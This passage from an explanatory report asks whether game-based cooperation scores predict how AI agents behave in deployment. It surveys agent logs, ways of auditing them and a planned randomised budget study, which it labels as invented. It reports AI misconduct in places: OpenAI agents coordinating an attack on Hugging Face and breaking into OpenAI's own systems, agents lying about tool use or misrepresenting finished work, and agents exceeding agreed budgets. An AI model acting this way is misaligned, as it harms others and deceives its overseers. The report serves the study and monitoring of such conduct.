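A researcher can make the copies differ more by training some to cooperate and others to compete. If the cooperative copies then keep more agreements, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing models, which differ in many other ways. But the result may depend on how the researcher trained the copies, and the differences between existing models don't come from that kind of training.

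None of these variants shows that the score will work for a new developer's model. Researchers can test this only on developers whose models they didn't use to build the forecasting rule. Affonso's sample would allow seven such tests, and four of the seven developers have only one or two models in it. Even if the rule passed all seven, it could still fail for up to about 35% of developers, at the 95% confidence level. That figure assumes that future developers will resemble these seven.

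## Which records of agents dealing with other agents exist, and who can use them?

AI agents leave much fuller records than people do. An agent's log can contain every message it read, every tool it used and sometimes its written reasoning. Researchers can download millions of these logs, but in most of them the agent works for a person or talks to other agents with little at stake. Companies hold most records of agents buying, selling or sharing resources.

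### What a usable log contains

Suppose a purchasing agent promises a supplier's agent payment within 30 days, but the money arrives after 45. A researcher needs to know five things before counting the late payment as uncooperative.

| What the log must show | What can go wrong without it | Who usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version behind the agent | The researcher matches the payment with another model's game score | The developer, and sometimes the buyer |
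| The agent's instructions, tools and approval rules | The buyer's order to pay late looks like the agent's own choice | The buyer |
| Who the partner was, and its model | A difficult partner makes the agent look unreliable | The supplier |
| What each agent knew and could have done | A bank failure looks like a broken promise | The buyer and the supplier, each for its own agent |
| The result | The researcher has nothing to predict | Both firms and the payment system |

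An agent's options are the hardest to recover, because a log lists what the agent did and the researcher has to work out what else it could have done from its tools and instructions. The log also has to include occasions when the agent could have gained at its partner's expense.

### Moltbook

The largest public collection of exchanges between agents probably comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site whose members are AI agents. It opened in January 2026 and now belongs to Meta. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments from the first 78 days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses a crawl that had reached 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 6 October 2026. Anyone can download either collection.

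The Observatory's records include an agent's name, self-description and owner's handle on X, but have no field for the model behind it. To identify the model, a researcher has to rely on what the agent writes about itself. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found self-descriptions for only 39% of agents, and these were a poor guide to what the agents posted about. About 6% of posts matched the posting agent's self-description closely enough to pass a threshold that 5% of random pairings would also pass.

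Not knowing the model is a serious gap because models can behave very differently in the same situation. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in simulated discussions. Under identical conditions, some models almost never adopted a norm and others almost always did.

The owners' instructions are private, but Moltbook's own are public and explain much of what the agents do. Agents fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and work through it. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined 41 archived snapshots of the site's instruction files and found six changes in 40 days. Hard limits on posting changed the agents' behaviour at once, while advice such as upvoting good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.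 A sudden rise in upvoting is therefore probably due to a new checklist.

It is also unclear how many of the agents are independent, or how much people influence what they post. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced 1.5 million registered accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. If one person sets up 88 agents with the same model and instructions, those agents provide little more evidence than a single agent. Lu and colleagues found that 66.1% of agents showed at least one sign of coordinated accounts, such as duplicated content or synchronised posting.

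Lu and colleagues also treat the verified X accounts attached to 35.2% of agents as a sign of human operators. But Moltbook asks owners to verify their agents through X, so a verified account doesn't show that a person wrote the posts. De Marzo and colleagues think there is too much activity for people to plausibly control individual posts, but accept that nobody can verify how autonomous the agents are.

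Few agents have anything like a relationship. A link means that one agent commented on another's post, and reciprocity is the share of links that run both ways. Feng and colleagues put reciprocity at 2.9% and Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Gautam and colleagues report 5.85%, but they count 1,774 two-way pairs, or 3,548 of 127,238 links, which is 2.8%.

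Missing comments lower these figures, because a two-way link is counted only if the data include comments in both directions. The Observatory has comments for only 24% of the posts that received any. But Zerhoudi and colleagues collected more than five times as many comments and still found very low reciprocity. In their data, 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma measures how an agent treats a partner it will meet again, and Moltbook offers few chances to observe that behavior.

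The agents also have little to gain or lose. The recorded results are mostly replies and votes, and only 0.31% of the votes in De Marzo and colleagues' data are downvotes. Cryptocurrency might be an exception. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses on the site, 3,529 of which had confirmed transactions. Those transactions are public, so a researcher could look for agents that promised to pay one another and check whether they did.

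### Coding agents and their users

The most detailed public logs come from programming. Developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, can assign a task to an agent and leave it to work. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects logs of 635,886 such sessions from 40,565 public repositories, covering May 2025 to September 2026. The logs contain the request, the agent's reasoning text and every tool call with its result, and they include failed sessions.

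GitHub recorded the model for about three quarters of the sessions. Nearly all of them used the same agent software, GitHub's Copilot, running different models. Richards and colleagues list the shared software as a limitation, but it would help a study of cooperation scores, because differences in software could explain little of the difference between models. The number of models is a bigger problem, since three model versions account for 53% of the sessions. Developers may also give harder tasks to better models, and the logs often omit the files containing a project's standing instructions.

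Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to share the results. They can compare the code an agent wrote with the code its user kept. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and abandoned sessions may be missing. The average success rating was 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 59 if users had abandoned another 20% of all sessions and each of those scored zero.

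Both collections mostly show an agent working for a person. The main exception is delegation, in which an agent hands part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. This happened in 48% of the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, and SWE-chat includes some of the subagents' transcripts. A researcher could compare what a subagent reported with what it did to test whether it reports honestly to a partner. But both agents work for the same user, so these logs can't show how an agent treats a stranger with different interests.

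### Agents that review other agents' work

Code review comes closer to a record of agents dealing with other agents. A developer or agent proposes a change to a project in a pull request, and others comment before the maintainers accept or reject it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) extracted cases in which AI agents both proposed and reviewed the change. They identified agents by the standard text that some products add to their work and by accounts that only the product's maker controls.

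Of 2.8 million pull requests by agents, 248,641 had at least one review by an AI product, and in 45,269 cases the reviewer was a different product from the author. The most common pairing was OpenAI's Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer. Reviewers from Google and CodeRabbit also reviewed Codex's work, and each reviewed work by several other agents. Researchers need this kind of overlap to separate an agent's conduct from its partner's effect. But projects choose their own agents, so a reviewer that looks strict may just work on harder projects.

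*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is a smaller collection with better information on results. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, with comments and reviews for 33,596 of them. For those 33,596, it also records whether the project accepted the change, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agents alone reviewed 58.8% of the reviewed pull requests in that set, and people alone reviewed 10.1%. It gives the share reviewed by both as 40.3%, but the share calculated from its counts is 31.1%. People may have read some of the pull requests counted as agent-only without leaving a comment.

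Outsiders can already run a preregistered study on such data. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) used a fixed version of AIDev, verified with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers completed their registration after the reviewing agents had started work but before the agent that fixed the code had run, so they had no complete results.

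The table compares the public collections with the list of requirements.

| Collection | Model | Instructions | Partner | Other options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook archives | Only if the agent mentions it | The site's, but not the owner's | Account name | Reply, vote or ignore, with little at stake | Replies and votes |
| AgentLogs | For 75% of sessions | The request, but often not the project's standing instructions | Usually a person | Partly clear from the tool calls | Whether the project accepted the work |
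| SWE-chat | At least the product | The user's requests | Usually a person, sometimes a subagent | Partly clear from the tool calls | Code the user kept |
| AIDev | Product only | At most a description of the task | People and agents who reviewed the work | Unclear | Whether the project accepted the work |
| AI-to-AI reviews | Product only | None | Product only | Unclear | Comments, which researchers could link to later changes |

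Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that one product may run several models and that different products may share a model, so a review by a "different" agent could be a model checking its own work. They also can't tell whether a person reviewed the same change. Even with this information, code review would be a limited test of cooperation, because author and reviewer are both supposed to aim for working code. An author that accepts a valid objection only has to fix the problem.

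### Why companies keep the rest

Developers and the firms that deploy agents have better records, but outsiders usually see only summaries. Richards and colleagues describe a study in which Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million conversations with coding agents but published only aggregate figures. Another project, TraceLab, released 4,265 conversations but first removed the users' requests, the tool inputs and everything the agents wrote, so nobody can tell from them whether an agent made a promise.

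Privacy is a good reason to be cautious about releasing these records. Negotiations can contain names, prices and bank details, and agents sometimes reveal private information. Zerhoudi and colleagues found leaked credentials, such as access keys, in public Moltbook data. Gautam and colleagues withheld the list of which agents follow which, because it might reveal groups of agents with the same owner. But researchers would need to know which agents share an owner to avoid counting them as independent.

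Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A purchasing agent's instructions may include the highest price it can accept, which suppliers would want to know. A developer may not want competitors to see how often its model breaks promises, especially if they don't publish the same figure.

Even a willing company may have records of only one side of an exchange. In the late-payment example, the buyer knows it told its agent to delay all payments, and the supplier knows its agent agreed to wait. Each agent's developer may see the messages but not the bank transfer. A marketplace operator can see the messages and payments but probably not the models or their instructions. Anthropic avoided part of this problem in Project Deal by running the marketplace itself.

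### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders study its private agent logs at least once. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

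They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them use its models heavily to analyse the data. In return, they accepted a narrow scope that mostly covered one week in July 2026. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat.

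OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had removed nothing important except where they noted it. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

Wijk and colleagues had real access, and the logs were unusually complete because OpenAI ran the agents on both sides of every exchange. But they studied a case that someone had already noticed because it went badly. To find out whether a cooperation score predicts such behaviour, researchers would also need access to ordinary cases in which agents could have misbehaved and didn't, and they would have to follow agents for months. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that even a full investigation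 of a single incident could take weeks or months. Since OpenAI chose whom to admit, other researchers can't check the findings against the same transcripts.

### What laws and promises would reach

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which normally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern risks that these services pose to society, and a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

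A researcher might use this law to study how agents behave on a very large marketplace. It wouldn't cover a dispute between two firms' purchasing agents, or a developer's logs from a service that the Commission hasn't designated. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, with or without independent experts, but it doesn't give researchers a general right to see logs.

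In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement isn't binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

An auditor could see logs that no academic researcher can, but this wouldn't give anyone else access. Much will depend on whether the auditors' contracts cover behaviour towards other agents and let them publish what they find. The six companies also don't hold most of their customers' payment and delivery records, so an auditor at a developer might find an agent's promise in the logs but be unable to check whether the agent kept it.

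### Sending the test to the data

Researchers can sometimes learn from conversations without seeing them. They can write code that checks whether an agent kept a promise, freeze it, and send it to the company that holds the logs. The company runs the code and returns only the totals. If the researchers have published a checksum of the code, others can later confirm which code they sent.

But a checksum doesn't show that the company ran that code, or that it used all the logs. A company could get a better result from the same code by leaving out its worst customer. An outside auditor could watch the run and check how the company selected the logs, which might be one of the most useful things the new US auditors could do. The researchers should also test the code on a few old logs that the study won't use, because real records contain surprises that invented ones don't.

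If agents on ten models deal with one another, there are 100 combinations of agent and partner. For each combination, researchers need two totals, the number of promises the agent could have broken and the number it kept. These 200 totals are enough to separate each agent's conduct from its partners' influence on it and to compare that conduct with the game scores. They include no conversation text.

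A total can still reveal what happened to a single promise if that promise is the only one in its combination. The company can prevent this by adding a small random number to each count, a method known as differential privacy. In a common version, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41/ε, where a smaller ε gives more protection. The table shows how much the noise adds to ordinary sampling error when an agent keeps 90% of its promises and ε is 1.

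| Promises in the total | Sampling error | Error from added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |

Protecting privacy therefore adds almost no error for common pairings but a lot for rare ones. This amount of noise hides a single promise. Hiding all the promises of a customer who has 50 in the same total would take 50 times as much noise and add about 7 points of error even to a total of 1,000.

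When two companies each hold half the record of an exchange, they can give every deal a shared number and send only their labels to a third party. The buyer would send the payment date and whether its agent was free to pay earlier, and the supplier would send the due date and whether its agent had agreed to a delay. The third party could then count broken promises without seeing the negotiations.

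Researchers can't check a doubtful label from totals alone. They need a secure room where they can read the conversations but take out only results that have been checked for private information. Statistical offices have long offered this for tax and health records, and the terms at OpenAI were similar. Researchers could combine the methods by running frozen code on all the logs and reading a few hundred conversations in the room to measure how often the code is wrong for each model. A university or regulator would be a better host than the company, which has an interest in which researchers are admitted and what results they take out.

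### Can public conversations replace private ones?

Another way around the barriers is to publish conversations with users' consent, but these may not resemble ordinary use. OpenAI can check this because it also has private data, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports such a check.

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let their chats be published without identifying details. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations, the same replay method that OpenAI uses with private conversations. They used an AI judge to look for 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, compared the rates with those in at least about 200,000 real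 conversations per model, and published only aggregate figures.

The forecasts from old chats were better than one might expect. Across all categories, they had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates and were off by an average factor of 3.6. As with OpenAI's other forecasts, some of that correlation comes from knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common. Sheahan and Carroll also made a stricter comparison, ranking the models within each category by their rates on WildChat and by their real rates. The average rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57.

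For five models, a rank correlation of 0.57 typically means that 70% to 75% of pairs of models are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. That would be useful to a buyer, and the reported p-value of 0.00002 makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the same five models appear in every category, and all come from one developer, so the result is good evidence that public chats can reveal differences between these models but weaker evidence that they would do so for other developers' models.

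Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also hid it from the judge. The average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it rose roughly threefold for concealed uncertainty, where the judge has to know what the model was thinking. A study of whether agents deceive their partners might have the same difficulty.

The six categories closest to the work of agents include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this difference, because 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The study doesn't show how well public chats would predict the behaviour of agents that work alone for hours. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and about two thirds of the sampled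 conversations had no more than two user messages. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in OpenAI's coding product.

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked a judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

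This is surprising, because many WildChat prompts are trivial and 3% of the conversations contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a broad tendency to behave safely, which also affects how models act in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both methods measure general quality.

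Release dates may also contribute, since both methods show similar trends over time. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

Whatever the explanation, 0.973 is the agreement between two tests. The comparison with real use gave 0.57, for fewer and more similar models.

Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of longer conversations that include tool use, which developers would check against their private data. For deals between agents, the owners on both sides would have to agree to publish the records. If 20% of firms were willing, and willing firms were no more likely than others to deal with each other, only 4% of deals could be published. Firms with reliable agents might be more willing to take part, which would make broken promises look rarer than they are.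 A developer or marketplace with access to all the deals could measure this bias by reporting how often agents broke promises in the published deals and in the rest, without publishing more conversations.

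## What would a complete validation study look like?

A company that runs its own agents can avoid most of the problems with existing logs, because it knows which model did each job and can assign models at random. The following study and its results are invented. The study tests whether models that show restraint in common-pool games also keep to agreed limits on a shared computing budget in deployment. It compares 24 models from ten families, with 2,000 deployment episodes per model.

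### A limit that agents can break

The company has agents run tests and analyse data overnight. In each session, four agents working for different departments share a pool of 400 computing credits, and each agrees beforehand to use at most 100. A meter shows each agent how much it has used and how many other jobs are waiting for leftover credits. An agent can do any job acceptably with 80 credits and better with 150, so it has a reason to exceed its limit but never needs to. An episode is one agent's part in one session, and a breach is an episode in which the agent goes over 100 credits without permission.

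The software stops agents at 120 credits rather than 100, because stopping them at 100 would give every model a perfect record. The company keeps 80 credits in reserve in case all four agents reach 120. Some cut-off is necessary, since *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) found that even agents trained to respect a budget sometimes exceed it. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 real overruns, also tested safeguards. A limit on the number of steps let one agent spend nearly nine times its budget, while software that reserved the cost before each call prevented any overspending.

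An agent that uses little of its budget isn't always showing restraint. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), one agent mistook a file with millions of entries for one with 49, answered those, and declared the task finished with about 99% of its budget left. The researchers therefore also record whether each job was done properly. They leave out warnings like the one Kumar and colleagues gave their report-writing teams, which told agents to finish immediately once only 15% of the budget remained. An agent given such a warning might stay within its limit only because it follows instructions.

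The study would count only sessions that start with other jobs already waiting. If it counted every session that ran short of credits, greedy models would create extra episodes for themselves and their partners. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) solved a similar problem in a trial of sales agents on 100 websites. It compared two models only among visitors who had started a chat, which was fair because visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells one of the agents and didn't register the trial, which are reasons to be more cautious about its results than about its design.

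### The game

The researchers use Kumar and colleagues' common-pool game, in which players share triple the value of whatever they leave in the pool. A model's restraint score is the fraction of its permitted tokens that it leaves in the pool, averaged over several wordings of the game and a fixed set of opponents. Each model plays with the same instructions and software that it will have in deployment.

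The researchers should first run a pilot to check that the models' scores differ enough to rank them. In Kumar and colleagues' data, only 0.5% of play in this game came close to the best joint outcome, compared with 64% in the Weakest-Link game. If nearly every model takes nearly everything, the ranking will depend on tiny differences, and the researchers should change the payoffs before starting the full study.

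### Choosing models and partners at random

Ordinary logs come from deployments where people choose which model does which job. Suppose two models are equally reliable, and each breaches its limit in 10% of hard jobs and 2% of easy ones. If employees give the first model 75% hard jobs and the second 25%, their logged breach rates will be 8% and 4%. A game in which the second model happened to score higher would then seem to predict its lower breach rate.

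Random assignment gives both models about the same mix of jobs, so both rates come out near 6%. Researchers could instead adjust ordinary logs for difficulty, but only if someone had recorded it. Random assignment also balances factors nobody recorded, such as how impatient the employee was.

The software also picks each agent's three partners at random from the other 23 models. Each pair of models appears together in about 260 of the 12,000 sessions. This is enough to estimate how a model affects its partners in general, though a 5% breach rate with one particular partner would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

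An agent's results can depend a lot on which model it deals with. In Project Deal, Anthropic ran one market whose deals people honoured and secretly ran three others in parallel. In two of the parallel markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. When Opus was selling, the average price was $24.18 if the buyer's agent was Haiku and $18.63 if it was Opus.

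Random assignment makes the breach rates comparable, but more restrained models may still differ from the others in capability or training. So a correlation between game scores and breach rates can show that the game predicts conduct without showing why.

### Who has done this before?

Developers already assign users to different models at random in live products. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a ten-week test that randomly gave each of 34,849 advertisers one of two models. One model's ads got 6.7% more clicks per view than the other's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports that Meta tests every update to its social chatbot models this way, typically giving the new model to 10% of users for a week.

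Most such tests compare two or three models, but some have included many more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which more than 500 professionals each worked with one of 13 models. *Copilot Arena* (2025) showed programmers suggestions from ten models in their own editors, and its ranking of the models differed from those of existing tests. It chose models partly to reduce waiting times, so the assignment wasn't purely random.

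In one precedent, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored ten versions of Meta's chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts and compared the scores with how often users gave the replies a heart in randomised live tests. The correlation was 0.95. We should expect a much lower correlation from a game, because this score came from a model trained to predict those hearts, and all ten versions had the same developer.

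The score also became less trustworthy when the developer trained on it. The most heavily trained version got 28% more hearts, but it included "bye" in its replies about four times as often, because users tend to give hearts to farewells. In Nie and colleagues' tests, one update did unusually well on the automatic score used in its training, but engaged users' time and activity fell by 2.9% after its release. These results are another reason to keep the game's exact wording and opponents secret until the study ends.

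### When random assignment is a bad idea

Researchers shouldn't test an unreleased model on live systems, because the model could cause the harm they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues point out this risk, and for coding agents they had another language model imitate the tools instead. When this simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only network access, an AI judge mistook its output for real tool output 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. Such a simulation is a reasonable substitute for live systems when testing models that aren't ready for real work.

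The budget study uses only released models that have passed the company's safety tests, and only jobs that can wait until morning, which rules out payroll and security alerts. Because it excludes models that failed the safety tests, the study can't show whether the game would have identified them.

The researchers also need rules for stopping early. Tannenbaum's trial paused an agent on any website where it made unauthorised offers in more than 0.1% of conversations or where complaints tripled. The trial paused agents on two sites and kept those sites' visitors in the analysis. Dropping a paused model from the budget study would remove some of the worst conduct from the results.

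Monitoring should cover more than the main outcome, because a model that never exceeds its computing limit might still delete another department's files. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it tried an update of GPT-4o on a small number of users. They seemed to like the update, and the company released it without noticing that it was too sycophantic.

Commercial objections are just as serious. A customer who pays for the best model won't want a random one, and Fortune (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's heaviest users cancelled subscriptions because they thought its coding agent had got worse. Customers may also lose money without realising it. People represented by Haiku in Project Deal got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. A company should therefore get consent, randomise only among models it would use anyway, or start with its own internal work, as this company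 does.

### The order of steps

1. The researchers fix the 24 model versions and write one set of instructions for all of them. Six families have two models in the study and four have three.
2. An outside trustee picks three families at random as hold-outs. Their seven models work alongside the others, but only the trustee can see how they behave.
3. All 24 models play the games, take the capability benchmarks and do 40 trial jobs each.
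4. The researchers register their plan, including the smallest correlation they would consider useful.
5. They test the assignment software by running one model under two labels. If its breach rates differ by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the software or the logs. A similar check failed on two of Tannenbaum's 100 websites.
6. The company runs the 12,000 sessions over three months, with all the models working throughout.
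7. People who don't know the models or their scores label the doubtful cases.
8. The researchers see the results for the seven open families and fit a rule that turns game scores into breach rates. They register forecasts for the hold-outs, and then the trustee releases the remaining results.
9. A second company repeats the study.

Software can label most episodes, because the meter records every credit. People need to label cases such as an agent that went over its limit after a partner wrote "take what you need". The labellers see the messages and meter readings but not the model names. A model's writing style might still identify it, so they also guess which model they were reading. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the researchers should check whether the result holds for the software-labelled episodes alone.

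With three hold-out families, the study can detect only large forecast errors. If the models' true breach rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an average forecast error of up to about 2 points across the seven hold-outs could easily be due to chance.

### Precise rates, imprecise correlation

Suppose one model breaches its limit in 100 of its 2,000 episodes. Its breach rate is 5%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 6%. If breach rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across models, about 94% of the variation in the observed rates reflects real differences between models, so running more episodes would hardly help.

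Suppose that restraint in the game has a correlation of 0.5 with the share of limits kept. If the 24 models were unrelated, the 95% interval would run from 0.12 to 0.75. With a within-family similarity of 0.5, the effective number of models drops to about 14 and the interval widens to about −0.04 to 0.81, so the researchers couldn't rule out a correlation of zero even after 48,000 episodes.

A second company helps most if it adds new models. If it tests 12 of the original models and 12 from five new families, the study will cover 36 models from 15 families in total. If the overall correlation is again 0.5, the interval allowing for families runs from about 0.09 to 0.77. Retesting the 12 original models shows whether their conduct is consistent across companies. If those that kept their limits at the first company don't also tend to keep them at the second, no fixed score can predict conduct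 at both.

### What the game has to beat

The researchers compare forecasts based on the game with forecasts from several other predictors:

- the average breach rate of all the models, which is the same forecast for everyone
- the breach rate of the model's previous version, where the company has one
- an average of several capability benchmarks, including one on managing a budget over many steps
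- the developer's other models
- the 40 trial jobs

The trial jobs may be the hardest to beat. With a breach rate of about 5%, 40 trial jobs will contain only about two breaches. But under the assumptions above, the breach rate in those 40 jobs would still correlate at about 0.5 with the model's true rate, the same as the game. If their errors were independent, combining the two measures would raise the correlation to about 0.63.

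The game is therefore most useful before a company can safely let a model do any real work, or when it wants to compare many models quickly. A company that has narrowed its choice to three models could skip the game and give each a few hundred trial jobs.

### What each result would justify

| Result | Justified use |
|---|---|
| More restrained models keep more limits, and the interval excludes zero after allowing for families | Ranking models to decide which to examine first |
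| The same, and forecasts for the hold-outs are accurate and beat the simple predictors | Forecasting breach rates, for example to decide how many credits to hold in reserve |
| The game improves on capability scores and trial jobs, and rejecting low scorers saves more than it costs | Screening |
| The correlation disappears once the forecast includes capability | No use, because the benchmarks are enough |
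| The game predicts breaches at the first company but not at the second | Ranking at the first company only |
| The interval includes both zero and useful correlations | No use until someone tests more families |
| The interval excludes every useful correlation | No use for this outcome |

The first company's result belongs in the second-to-last row, even though its correlation of 0.5 sounds impressive. Only the combined result from both companies would justify ranking models. The results support each of these uses only for the kind of limit and the kind of work studied here.

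### When a null result is informative

If the correlation at the first company had been exactly zero, the interval allowing for families would have run from −0.53 to 0.53. That would refute a seller's claim of a 0.8 correlation, but it would not show whether the game is as useful as a good hiring test. Ruling out correlations above 0.3 would require more than 70 models from about 30 families, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

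A null result also means little if the models' breach rates barely differ. If their true rates had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, most of the observed differences would be due to chance, and even a score that tracked the true rates perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the observed rates. The same problem arises if the game scores barely differ, or if the software effectively enforces the limit for the agents.

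The trial jobs help to tell these cases apart. If they predict later breaches and the game doesn't, the outcome was predictable and the null result counts against the game. If neither predicts breaches, the problem may be the outcome or the labels. A null result for the game would be valuable if its interval were narrow and the trial jobs did predict breaches, because companies could then stop using this game to choose agents for shared budgets.

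### The cost of each mistake

Even a game that clearly predicts breaches may not be worth using to reject agents. Suppose accepting a bad agent costs the company $4,000 a year in delayed work, and rejecting a good one costs $2,000 because the replacement is more expensive. Rejecting flagged agents saves money only if the share of them that are bad is greater than

cost of rejecting a good agent / (cost of rejecting a good agent + cost of accepting a bad one),

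which is 2,000/6,000, or one third.

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate agents are bad and the company rejects the 32 with the lowest game scores. The table shows what would happen at three correlations: the estimate of 0.5 and the two ends of its interval for unrelated models. It assumes scores and breach rates follow bell curves.

| True correlation | Bad agents accepted | Good agents rejected | Share of rejected agents that are bad | Total cost |
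|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 20 | 0 | – | $80,000 |
| 0.12 | 12 | 24 | 25% | $96,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 38% | $72,000 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 16 | 50% | $48,000 |

Screening could therefore save the company $32,000 or cost it an extra $16,000, and the study can't show which. At all three correlations, rejecting low scorers would save money if a bad agent cost $20,000 instead of $4,000, and lose money if it cost $1,000.

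Companies should set these costs before they see the results. Tannenbaum did something similar when comparing a sales agent with human staff, planning to accept up to 10% fewer sales because a conversation with the agent cost $0.06 instead of $3.40. But the results section gives the margin as 7%, and without a registration readers can't tell when it changed. The agent passed under either margin, since the interval for the difference in sales ran from −5% to +6%.

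A company could also make its mistakes less serious by giving low scorers 200 more trial jobs instead of rejecting them, with a lower cut-off and a person watching the meter. Under the same assumptions, the breach rate in those jobs would correlate at about 0.8 with the agent's true rate. Most of the good agents that scored low in the game would then get the work.
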